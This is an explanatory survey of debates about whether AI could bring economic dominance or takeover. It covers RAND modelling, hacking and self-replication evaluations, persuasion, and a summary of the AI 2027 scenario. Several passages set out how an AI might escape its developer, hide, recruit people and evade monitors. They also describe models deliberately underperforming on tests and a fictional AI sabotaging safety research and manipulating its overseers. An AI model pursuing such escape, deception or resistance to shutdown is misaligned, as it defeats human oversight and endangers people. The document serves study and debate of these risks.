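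Copying would happen by default because it is profitable. AI labour is most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States, so American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad. An AI system might teach workers in a German factory to build better robots, which could then build the next generation in Germany. If several AI companies competed for the contract, the German company might keep most of the gain.

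Each of these sales makes both parties richer, but the rest of the world also learns something from it, which weakens American dominance without hurting the seller. So a government that wanted to outgrow the world would have to forbid sales its own companies wanted to make. It would give up income now for a larger share of the world economy later, and it might lose customers to China. Davidson doubts that the United States is coordinated enough for this, or that its citizens would want to exclude other democracies. He sees two ways it could happen. A small group might seize power and use obedient AI systems to run the government and control trade. More probably, the United States and its allies might form a bloc and extend current export controls on chips to outgrow authoritarian states.

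His last objection is that excluding others would set a precedent. If 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may refuse to join in the first time. He answers that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away. The second answer is better because governments already do this, but it applies only to a country that alone produces more than half of world output.

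Even a successful leader might not stay dominant, because others would eventually catch up once it reached the limits of technology. Davidson suggests that it could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space, since only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. He leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could claim much more than 60% of those resources.

He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to block diffusion. He is unsure whether any country will make that effort.

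### One company against the world

In an appendix, Davidson asks whether a single company could do the same. He considers this less likely than a country doing so, but "strikingly plausible". A company has the advantage that it can more easily avoid sales that would help its rivals, because one management decides on all of them.

The company first needs a monopoly on frontier AI. It might get one by being the first to automate AI research, then using the resulting lead to buy most of the world's AI chips, obtain favourable regulation or sabotage competitors. It would then control nearly all of the world's best thinking, but thinking alone can't do physical work. The company would next need to acquire more physical capital (factories, machines, buildings and other productive equipment) than everyone else combined. Davidson puts the world's stock of physical capital at about $400 trillion,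 four times yearly world output.

No company could buy that much, so it would have to build machines that build more machines. Davidson generously assumes that the company acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before a rival catches up. If the stock doubles every month, it reaches

$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion.

A trillion dollars is more than Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned to invest in 2026. The doubling time matters even more. Davidson's own estimate of the doubling time just after AGI is about a year. At that rate, the company would have $1.7 trillion after nine months and would need more than eight years to reach $400 trillion.

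| Doubling time | Capital after ten weeks | After nine months |
|---|---|---|
| One month | $5 trillion | $512 trillion |
| Three months | $1.7 trillion | $8 trillion |
| One year | $1.1 trillion | $1.7 trillion |

In the record of models from 2025 and 2026, the median lead of one developer over the next was ten weeks. Even with monthly doubling, a lead of that length would not be nearly enough for economic dominance.

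Davidson later decided that his comparison of the company's machines with everyone else's should have started after an intelligence explosion in software, when the AI designing the robots would be far better than AGI. That makes rapid doubling more plausible. In the discussion of his essay, he sketched a case in which the company has a six-month lead, $250 billion of capital and robots that double in a month at first and faster later. Six monthly doublings of $250 billion give only $16 trillion. To reach $400 trillion in six months, the company's capital would have to double every 17 days on average. He said he would still bet against the company.

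Kokotajlo defended the company's chances in the same discussion. He repeated his 2019 point that spying would not speed up as the leader's research did, and extended it to copying, arguing that a new robot would be obsolete by the time German engineers had taken it apart and understood it. Davidson replied that the Germans would have AI too, and that copying should speed up as much as inventing does. They were picturing different situations, as Kokotajlo meant a period in which only one builder has superintelligence. He agreed that diffusion would be fast if everyone had it, and Davidson agreed that, after an explosion as fast as the one in *AI 2027*, AI six months behind might be too weak to help.

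Kokotajlo's hypothetical company would fund itself by selling software, drugs, films and consulting. It would spend the income on raw materials and labour to build an industry of robots that made more robots. Once that industry was large enough, the company would no longer need customers. He thought there was more than a 5% but less than a 50% chance that superintelligent systems could design and build self-replicating nanotechnology in under three months by renting thousands of laboratories. Davidson accepted the 5% figure.

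They also disagreed about how much bargaining power companies like ASML would have. Davidson pointed out that an AI company in a hurry would need such firms' machines and unwritten know-how, and that they could demand a large part of the profits. ASML could also wait six months and deal with the second-placed AI company instead. Kokotajlo thought the leader could buy ASML, hack it, bribe its staff or hire its suppliers. Davidson doubted that hacking would work, because ASML keeps its secrets on computers with no internet connection and in its engineers' heads. He expected that working around ASML would take many months, which would use up a lead of only a few months. He thought Kokotajlo's best argument was that the leader might sabotage its rivals and so extend its lead from months to years.

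Most of the company case therefore rests on an intelligence explosion that has not happened and on robots nobody can build yet. But it makes the resources factor in the takeover formula more concrete, because readers can ask how fast factories would have to copy themselves and check whether any do.

### RAND's model

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, built a model to find out when an early lead in AGI fades and when it grows. The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them:

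- the technology gap, or how much more each unit of human or AI labour can produce in the leading bloc;
- the deployment gap, or how much more widely the leader uses AI in its economy;
- the hardware gap, or how much more equipment the leader has for running AI.

Each gap tends to shrink as the follower copies the leader and invests. But the gaps can also widen one another. Better technology encourages wider use, wider use produces experience that improves the technology, and the extra income pays for more hardware.

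When hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly, two equations describe what happens after the initial head start ends. Write *x* for the technology gap and *z* for the deployment gap, both measured as logarithms so that zero means equality:

change in *x* per year = *a* × *x* + *β* × *z*

change in *z* per year = *ρ* × *x* + *b* × *z*

Here *a* and *b* are the rates at which each gap would change on its own, and a negative rate means that it shrinks. If *a* is −0.14, for example, the technology gap halves in about five years. The strength with which deployment improves technology is *β*, and the strength with which technology encourages deployment is *ρ*. The blocs converge if

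*a* + *b* < 0 and *a* × *b* > *β* × *ρ*.

Suppose *a* and *b* are both −0.2, so their product is 0.04. If *β* and *ρ* are 0.1 each, their product is 0.01 and the lead fades. If they are 0.9 each, their product is 0.81 and the lead grows, even though each gap would shrink if left alone. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel. In an intelligence explosion, *a* is positive, meaning that a technology gap widens by itself. Sytsma assumes that *b* is always negative, so any positive *a* violates the second condition.

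A shortage of chips or power changes the conditions, because the leader can no longer use its AI as widely as it would like. This looks as if it should help the follower. But a richer leader can spend more on hardware. Let *c* be the rate at which the hardware gap changes on its own, and *μ* the strength with which extra income increases it. With fast investment, the blocs now converge if

*a* + *c* + *μ* < 0 and *a* × (*c* + *μ*) > *β* × *μ*.

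With *a* at −0.15, *c* at −0.20 and *μ* at 0.05, the left side of the second condition is 0.0225, so the lead grows if *β* is above 0.45. A shortage can therefore protect the leader if the leader can buy its way out faster than the follower.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the values of these quantities, so Sytsma drew 4,000 sets of them at random from wide ranges and simulated 20 years for each. He varied the length of the head start and whether investment responded quickly or slowly. He counted a lead as extreme if the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's, which requires the leader's income to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster for 20 years. The table gives the percentage of runs with each outcome.

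| Head start | Investment | Lead fades | Lead grows, but less than 100-fold | Lead reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4 | 33.8 | 45.8 |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6 | 37.6 | 38.8 |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2 | 27.0 | 52.8 |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2 | 33.0 | 44.8 |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6 | 22.8 | 56.6 |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0 | 34.4 | 45.6 |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6 | 16.4 | 62.0 |
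| 24 months | Slow | 20.2 | 21.4 | 58.4 |

The lead fades in about a fifth of runs, however long the head start is. When the lead grows, the main effect of a longer head start is that the lead reaches 100-fold sooner. In runs where the lead grows but stays under 100-fold, the leader is on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 included an intelligence explosion. Another 80 reached it through reinvestment in hardware, and two through the development flywheel alone. Sytsma concludes that an intelligence explosion is sufficient for economic dominance but not necessary.

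The high overall rate comes largely from the choice of ranges. Sytsma drew *a* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about 62% of runs. A 100-fold gap followed in roughly 78% of those runs and in only 5% or 6% of the rest. A reader who gives an intelligence explosion a 10% chance but accepts the rest of the model should therefore expect a 100-fold gap about 13% of the time, rather than half the time. The upper limit of 0.50 is a rough guess. It comes from assuming that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up.

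So far the evidence on *a* favours the follower, since leads between AI developers have shown no clear tendency to widen. But this evidence comes from before any company had automated its research, and *a* could change sign later.

### Stopping a lead once it has opened

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. Under "full-stack denial", the follower slows the leader's research and restricts its hardware. Under "ecosystem containment", it limits how widely other countries use the leader's AI. The figures show how often each response, at full strength, prevented a 100-fold gap by year 20.

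| Response | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Acting earlier helped. With an intelligence explosion, strong denial prevented a 100-fold gap about a quarter of the time if it began early enough. Sytsma's summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage* gives the median time to a 100-fold gap as about 10 years with an explosion and 14.5 years without one, although in some cases with an explosion the gap took only three years to develop.

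He concludes that timing matters more than strength. This fits the runs with an explosion better than the runs without one. In the latter, strong denial worked almost as well when it started somewhat later, and at the five-fold point a strong version prevented 93% of extreme gaps while a weak version prevented 30%. It is also unclear how a follower would carry out denial, since today's chip restrictions are imposed by the leader on its rival.

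The model's assumptions limit what it can show about takeover. It assumes that AI can fully replace human labour, though an appendix finds that imperfect replacement would not necessarily prevent dominance. It also assumes that AI systems stay under control and do what their operators intend, so only people can take over in the model, and it does not estimate the chance that an AI system would gain the leader's wealth for itself. Its actors are whole economies, so the results would apply to a company only if that company controlled an economy.

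### The economists' forecasts

Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with official and private baselines of 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run.

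The economists surveyed also considered a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. In that scenario, they forecast growth of 3.3% in 2030 and 3.5% in 2050 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reviews older estimates, which are similar or lower. One projection, using a budget model from the Wharton business school, has AI raising output by only 1.5% by 2035. The OECD expects AI to add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the countries most exposed to it.

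At such rates, no country would soon produce more than the rest of the world combined. If the United States grew at 3.5% a year and everyone else at 2.5%, its share of world output would take about 113 years to rise from a quarter to half. With the 26-point growth advantage in Sytsma's extreme runs, that would take less than five years.

The economists' reasons are mostly about physical limits. Some of those surveyed for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* said that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. Others pointed out that power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build, that chips and energy are scarce, and that businesses are slow to adopt new tools. These are good reasons to doubt that capital could double every month, but weaker reasons to doubt that it could double every few years, since the main obstacle to such growth in rich economies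 may have been that they could not manufacture workers.

The two sides also describe somewhat different worlds. In the economists' rapid scenario, 55% of American adults are still working or looking for work in 2050, so people remain an important part of production. Davidson and Sytsma consider an economy that no longer needs human workers. The forecasts are therefore strong evidence against economic dominance from AI that resembles an unusually good new tool, but they don't settle what would happen if machines could do everything, including building more machines.

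### Wealth and control

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace objected to Davidson that a country can be far richer than another and still be unable to rule it. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either country, because both could answer an attack with nuclear weapons. Davidson agreed that his essay should have addressed this, but replied that a country whose economy had outgrown the rest of the world's would also have much better technology, and might eventually be able to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before they could be used.

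That reply also depends on income becoming political or military power, which the growth argument doesn't establish. Sytsma states that his model measures income, and that whether income becomes power of either kind depends on institutions, deterrence and choice. A company would face the problem of turning income into power much sooner than a country would, because its factories stand on land that some government polices and can tax.

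## How software could gain control of people and machines

A rich company still has to obey the police, and an AI system inside that company starts from a weaker position. It runs on chips that other people own, and at first it can only send data to other computers. To take over, it would need people to follow its directions or machines to act for it. The proposed ways of gaining this control are breaking into computers, persuading or paying people, using weapons, accepting authority that people hand over, and operating robots and factories.

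A person who used an AI to take over, such as a chief executive who kept command of the system, would already have a bank account, a legal identity and employees. An AI acting alone would therefore face the greatest obstacles.

### How hard it is to conquer the world

Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay from the days of GPT-3, considers what an AI system could do without the inventions that make takeover stories sound like science fiction. It leaves out advanced nanotechnology (machines built molecule by molecule), an intelligence explosion, and any power of persuasion beyond that of the best human con artist. The remaining system is like a company the size of Google whose employees read one another's minds, remember as much as they like and think a hundred times as fast as ordinary people. Nintil believes such a system could still threaten humanity if it had enough time. The essay assumes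 that the system is hostile and that every safeguard has failed, so it doesn't estimate how likely this scenario is.

How much such a system could do also depends on its surroundings. A system running in a small data centre in seventeenth-century London, or in the Amazon jungle, would achieve very little. On the modern internet, it can rent computing power from companies that know little about their customers, and it can pass for a human in text, voice or video. Even there, Nintil concludes, a system without nanotechnology needs either human cooperation or many general-purpose robots. Both are hard to get secretly.

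### Breaking into computers

An AI system taking this route needs a network connection, hacking skill and enough time before anyone notices. It could gain money, secrets, more chips and control of any computer-operated machinery. Human hackers have already managed much of this. Nintil's examples include Stuxnet, malicious software that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges, and a 2021 attack on an American pipeline operator, which paid $5 million to get its business running again. The credit agency Equifax took over two months to notice that intruders had reached the records of 147 million people.

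The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures their hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, gives results for a simulated company network where a complete attack takes 32 steps. A version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The Anthropic model was also the first to complete a second range, in 3 of 10 attempts. Both networks were small and undefended, and the models started with access to them. AISI warned that the results do not show how well these skills would work against defended real-world systems.

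If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a system would have to succeed at each one 98.4% of the time to finish them all 60% of the time. A system that reliable would get through ten such networks without a failure only 0.6% of the time. But with unlimited retries, it would get through all ten after about 17 attempts on average. The result therefore depends heavily on whether a failed attempt alerts somebody, which the tests could not measure because nobody was defending the networks.

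In December AISI reported that two OpenAI models had solved a harder range, a simulated company network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours to solve the range, which AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing. AISI calls the results a floor for the models' abilities, partly because the models carried out original security research of a kind it had not seen from a model before.

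The new range had no human defenders either, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, and is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

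Breaking into a state's computers would fall well short of taking over the state. A system in full control of a ministry's network could read the ministry's plans, alter its records and stop its payments, but it could not make soldiers accept an order their officers disowned. Officials could disconnect the machines, restore old copies of the data and meet in person, though with considerable disruption. Haigh advises organisations to prepare for this kind of isolation and recovery. Hacking would give a system more power in a country where more machinery is controlled over a network. In one RAND scenario, AI controls robots and drones along with the systems that run water and power supplies.

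### Surviving outside the developer's data centre

A developer can switch off an AI system that runs on the developer's chips, no matter how many networks the system has entered. To avoid being switched off, the system would have to copy itself to other hardware, keep paying for that hardware or stealing it, and stay hidden.

AISI tests some of the necessary abilities with a set of tasks called RepliBench, such as passing the identity checks that financial companies require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers 11 of RepliBench's 20 evaluations. On those 11, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The best models were good at simplified versions of the early stages (obtaining money and computing power) but struggled to install a copy on the new hardware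 and keep access to it.

AISI tests these tasks separately and simulates services such as payment processors and cloud providers where it can. It therefore concludes that a model probably can't replicate on its own if it can't do all the tasks, but might still fail even if it can do each one. If an escape had four independent stages and a model passed each one 60% of the time, it would complete the escape only 13% of the time.

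AISI thought the 2025 models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had no evidence of any model spontaneously trying to replicate. The 2026 intrusions by companies' own agents came after these tests, as did the case in AISI's *Incident Report* in which agents under test acted against real people and organisations. The 2025 figures may well understate what current systems can do.

An AI system's size also limits where it can be copied. GPT-3 needed about 350 gigabytes of memory, far more than a personal computer has, and the Nintil essay predicted that more capable systems would need even more. If only large data centres can host such a system, a handful of cloud companies could protect most of the useful hardware even if 99.99% of personal computers stayed vulnerable. Carl Shulman, who reviewed the essay, objected that spreading the work over many machines is more practical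 than the essay suggested. He added that a system could seize a large share of a data centre's computing power without the owners noticing. In early 2026, METR found that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but not a highly robust one, which is compatible with both views.

### Persuading and paying people

People can supply what software lacks, such as passwords, signatures and physical labor. To recruit them, a system needs a way to reach them, some knowledge of what they care about, and money if persuasion isn't enough. The attempt can fail because people talk to one another, change their minds and go to the police.

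*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from AISI and Oxford, provides the best recent evidence on persuasion. AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. The donations are stronger evidence than changed survey answers would be, because people gave up money. But donating is legal and usually takes a few minutes. To take over a state, a system would have to persuade officials or officers to break the law, probably for months, while colleagues, journalists and perhaps other AI systems urged them not to.

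Recruiting a group is also riskier than recruiting one person. Suppose a plot needs 20 officials and each has a 20% chance of reporting it. The chance that none of them does is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. If each has a 1% chance of reporting it, that chance rises to about 82%.

A system could lower the chance of being reported by hiring people who don't know what they are working for. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* suggests that an AI might steal from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and pay people to do whatever it needed. Nintil sketches a company whose reclusive founder exists only online and whose human deputy handles everything that has to happen in person. Its weak point is the staff, who might wonder how so few people were achieving so much. If the owners keep what the system earns, as Grace expected, it would also need income that they didn't know about.

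Nintil doubts that anyone, human or machine, can persuade people of anything at all. Advertisers have had strong reasons to find a way to do this, yet they rarely sell people things they weren't already close to wanting. Hitler was a gifted speaker, but he drew on an anger that many Germans already felt after the First World War, and no speaker could have won them over to the cause of making paperclips. The results from Hackenburg and colleagues count against the idea that human experts have already reached the limit of persuasion, but they don't show that a system could persuade a whole population to adopt an arbitrary goal. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* describes an AI manipulating news and social media so thoroughly that people might not resist at all, but it admits that this is speculation.

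### Weapons

A weapon can destroy opponents or frighten them into obedience. A system would have to gain control of existing weapons or the means to make them, and it would probably need human accomplices. A credible threat might reveal that the system exists, as Nintil notes, which would give governments a reason to hunt for it. If they refused to negotiate, the system could back down or attack people whose work it might still need.

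Most of the evidence on biological weapons concerns people using AI rather than AI acting alone. AISI asked non-experts to write instructions for a virology procedure. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds differ from probabilities, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, this ratio would imply a success rate of about 54% in the AI group.

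Writing instructions is easier than following them. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work with or without help from mid-2025 models. They found no significant difference on the main outcome, but the trial was too small to show that the models were useless. With two groups of about 76 people, a trial would fail to detect even a doubling of the success rate from 10% to 20% more than half the time. The models are also now well over a year old.

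*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) had argued from examples that models could already guide motivated users in developing such weapons. The trial is a reason to doubt that this holds for an average beginner, but it provides little evidence about someone with training and a strong motive. In any case, someone could kill a great many people with a biological weapon without gaining the police force or tax office needed to govern.

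Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger is the power artificial superintelligence would confer, whether or not a system escapes human control. He imagines a doomsday cultist asking such a system for help starting a pandemic. A well-designed model might refuse, but somebody could build one that wouldn't, or remove the safeguards from an existing one. Critics reply that hardly anyone wants to end the world. Nielsen's counterexample is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s. Its leaders made chemical and biological weapons to try to bring about an apocalypse, and its attacks killed dozens of people. He worries that AI would supply the competence such groups have mostly lacked.

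Nielsen thinks the best reply is that police, controls on laboratory equipment and defensive AI would deal with smaller problems as they arose, as societies usually have. He expects this to work in the short term but fail if capabilities improve faster than institutions can adapt. The missing-actor objection does little to weaken his argument, because this kind of catastrophe can happen without leaving a ruler. For the same reason, his argument gives little support for predicting a takeover.

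RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines whether an AI could wipe out humanity through nuclear war, pathogens or climate change, leaving aside whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who led the research, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat.

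They concluded that even if an AI fired all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, when a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. The team did find engineered pandemics a plausible extinction threat, provided that the AI could also reach the communities that isolated themselves. They also thought that industrial production of greenhouse gases much more potent than carbon dioxide could make the Earth uninhabitable. In every case, the AI would need to:

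- adopt extinction as an objective;
- gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants;
- persuade people to help, and hide its actions for long enough;
- keep going without humans to support it.

The team concluded that an AI lacking any of these would fail. They thought somebody could plausibly create an AI with all of them, perhaps unintentionally.

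A takeover would be easier than extinction in some respects. The AI wouldn't have to find the last survivors, and it could keep alive the workers who ran its power stations. But it would have to stop billions of living people from taking control back. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* calls RAND's main conclusion vastly overconfident because RAND's researchers left out much of the reasoning behind experts' fears, including scenarios in which humans have already lost control. An AI that already ran the world's industry and media would face few of the obstacles on RAND's list, but this doesn't explain how it would gain that control in the first place.

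### Authority that people hand over

People might also give a system control because it does a job well. The system would need a record of useful work and owners willing to rely on it. It would then get legal access, a budget and staff who carried out its decisions as part of their jobs. AISI reports that people are increasingly entrusting AI agents with high-stakes activities such as transferring assets.

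In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe how people could transfer important authority to AI and gradually lose influence until they have no realistic way to regain it. They stress that delegation alone doesn't lead to this outcome, because people may keep the right to make the final decision, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement.

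Suppose a city lets an AI system run its electricity grid. While the old engineers still work there, the city can go back to human control in a day. Twenty years later the engineers have retired, and going back would mean weeks of power cuts. The council still has the legal right to take back control but is much less likely to use it, so a system with goals of its own could do more that the council opposes without being removed.

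Still, controlling a grid would not be enough for a takeover. Something similar would have to happen to police forces, courts and armed forces in many countries, and a visible failure in one place would warn the others. This route is slow and public, so people would have far more time to reverse it than they would in a secret attack, but they may find fewer moments when reversing it seems worth the trouble.

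### Robots and the need for human industry

With enough robots, an AI system could manage without human helpers, but it would have to build the robots or take over ones that people had built. RAND warns that millions of robots could be a single software update away from embodying a hostile AI. It also expects the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most contexts, and thinks companies could reduce the danger by properly applying existing good practice for computer-controlled machinery. Nintil suggests that hacking an army of robots might be easier than manipulating human soldiers, and that an arms race could lead states to let AI run parts of their forces long before anyone builds AGI.

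Stolen robots and the chips running the system would still need electricity, spare parts and repairs. If a system held 100,000 chips and 10% of the working chips failed each year, about 35,000 would be left after ten years without replacements from human factories. The system would probably lose power much sooner, since a large data centre can draw hundreds of megawatts from equipment that people maintain. A system that destroyed human industry too early would therefore disable itself, which is why RAND's list includes the ability to keep going without humans.

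A common reply is that the system would wait. Nintil expects a hostile AI to work with people at first, because it would need them to get physical resources, and to consider releasing a plague only once it had a base of power that didn't depend on them. But waiting is also risky, because a system with a 5% chance of being discovered each month would have only about a 16% chance of staying hidden for three years.

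A system that worked openly and concealed only its goals would be harder to catch, but its owners might replace it. AI models improve so quickly that a system that waited several years would face much more capable ones. It would have to influence their goals or prevent anyone from building them.

Defenders of takeover stories can also reply that people will automate industry first. Companies have commercial reasons to put robots in mines, power stations and factories, and both Davidson and Kokotajlo imagined robots that build more robots. The AI system would need a complete chain of production, from ore to finished chips and power stations, that could repair itself. This chain wouldn't need to match the rest of the world's physical capital, as Davidson's company would, but nobody knows how small it could be.

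Nintil is unsure that a system could develop good robots without trial and error and experts on site, and expects that somebody would eventually notice a fully automated factory. That is a good objection today, but it would be a poor one if automated factories were common, because one more would attract no attention. An AI's dependence on human industry therefore makes a takeover in the next few years much less plausible, but this protection would weaken as companies automated the work.

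### Intelligence and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more general objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as people thousands of years ago, but better technology gives them far more power. A highly intelligent system need not be powerful, and people can restrict its power even if they can't restrict its intelligence. Engineers already know many ways to do this, such as giving a system only the access its task requires, monitoring what it does, and installing cut-outs that stop it when something goes wrong.

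The distinction helps explain why high test scores don't settle arguments about takeover. But a system can use intelligence to acquire power. A model good enough at hacking can gain access that nobody gave it, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026. Companies also grant access willingly, because an agent that has to ask permission for everything is less useful. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that defenders will have AI too, along with most of the hardware. In that case the outcome depends on which side improves faster, and tests on the cyber ranges have so far covered only the attackers.

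Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a system has to perform reliably in less important work before anyone trusts it with important decisions, so dangerous faults should show up early. This is convincing for a system that is merely unreliable, but less so for one that behaves well because it has recognised a test. AISI found that models can deliberately underperform on tests when researchers prompt them to, and cites evidence that they can do this subtly enough to fool automated monitors. It had not found a model underperforming deliberately without being prompted.

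They predicted that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The canvassing result from Hackenburg and colleagues is a counterexample if giving money away counts as acting against one's interests, but many of the donors presumably wanted to help.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that AI systems at the time could not cause humanity to lose control. For that to happen, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), AI would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. OpenAI's agents got into real systems that summer, but the company could still shut them down once it understood what they were doing.

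Narayanan and Kapoor recommend precautions for owners to take against their own systems. In the version of Grace's story where the chief executive is the one who takes control, he decides how much access the system gets, so these precautions will stop him only if somebody else has the authority to enforce them.

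## Scenarios that name the builder or the person in charge

Four works from 2025 are attempts to describe a whole takeover, from who builds the AI to who ends up in power. In *AI 2027*, a short story by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, and the middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a fictional company trains an AI system that takes over. In the fourth, a research report on coups, the person who seizes power already runs an AI company, a government or an army.

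### OpenBrain and DeepCent

Kokotajlo wrote *AI 2027* with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people. In the scenario, the builder is OpenBrain, an American company they invented "to avoid singling out any one existing company". Its competitors are 3 to 9 months behind. China's leading developer is called DeepCent.

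The scenario gives figures for OpenBrain that can be compared with those of real companies. Its best public model at the end of 2025 took 10²⁷ FLOP to train, about twice the estimate for Grok 4. In 2026 it spends $40 billion on compute, roughly Anthropic's annual rate of spending on compute and infrastructure that autumn. By August 2027 OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI compute, and China has 10%. OpenAI was using about 9% at the end of 2025, so it would have to more than double its share in under two years to match OpenBrain. The American government in the story also has a plan to take the trailing companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share to 50%.

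OpenBrain's lead matters more and more because the company uses its models for research. AI 2027 measures the effect with a progress multiplier, the number of weeks of ordinary human research that a company gets through in one week. The multiplier covers only better methods, which the scenario credits with about half of current AI progress, and leaves out added chips. OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 10 in June and 25 in August. DeepCent's is 10 that August, so OpenBrain's lead is then growing by 15 months' worth of ordinary research each month.

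This largely avoids the mistake Kokotajlo found in his 2019 argument. OpenBrain's own systems do most of its research and it keeps the best of them in-house, so it can accumulate secrets nearly as fast as its research advances. Chinese spies pass on some of the secrets until the government catches the last spy in August. But the widening gap between developers is a forecast about automated research, and real developers' leads did not clearly widen in 2025 and 2026.

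The theft of OpenBrain's weights is one of the scenario's most detailed steps. In February 2027, Chinese agents use an insider's administrator access to copy a model called Agent-2. They take about 4% of the three-terabyte file from each of about 25 servers, slowly enough to avoid an obvious jump in network traffic, and finish in under two hours. The theft keeps DeepCent in the race, but DeepCent has too few chips to keep up and by the summer is working at about half OpenBrain's pace.

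### Why nobody stops OpenBrain

Several people in the story could stop OpenBrain, and they learn of the warning signs in time to do so. In September 2027, the company's older model, Agent-3, is testing a new one, Agent-4. Agent-3 finds that adding random noise to Agent-4's workings improves its performance on some safety research, as if the noise were disrupting an effort to sabotage it. Other tests suggest that Agent-4 thinks about deception and takeover surprisingly often. None of this is proof, but a whistleblower gives the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*, Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign leaders demand a pause.

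The White House responds by setting up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain. DeepCent is two months behind, and the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. AI 2027 also has a second ending, in which OpenBrain slows down.

This answers the question about interference better than most takeover stories do. The committee has the authority to stop the project and has heard the case for doing so, but it continues because it fears China more. Hendrycks and colleagues expected officials to reason this way in a close race. China's behaviour is less convincing. Its leaders know they are losing and have had spies inside OpenBrain for years, yet they use them to steal and later ask for a treaty. Under the theory of mutual sabotage, they should have been spoiling OpenBrain's training runs long before they asked. The Americans do try to sabotage DeepCent, but fail because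 it has cut its main site off from outside networks.

### From adviser to ruler

In *AI 2027*'s race ending, Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 learns the company's internal politics by reading company messages and email, and makes sure the committee sees evidence that encourages trust, so the committee gives it more freedom to act. By December 2027 it is advising cabinet officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress. It could attempt a coup, but it waits because people could probably still switch it off.

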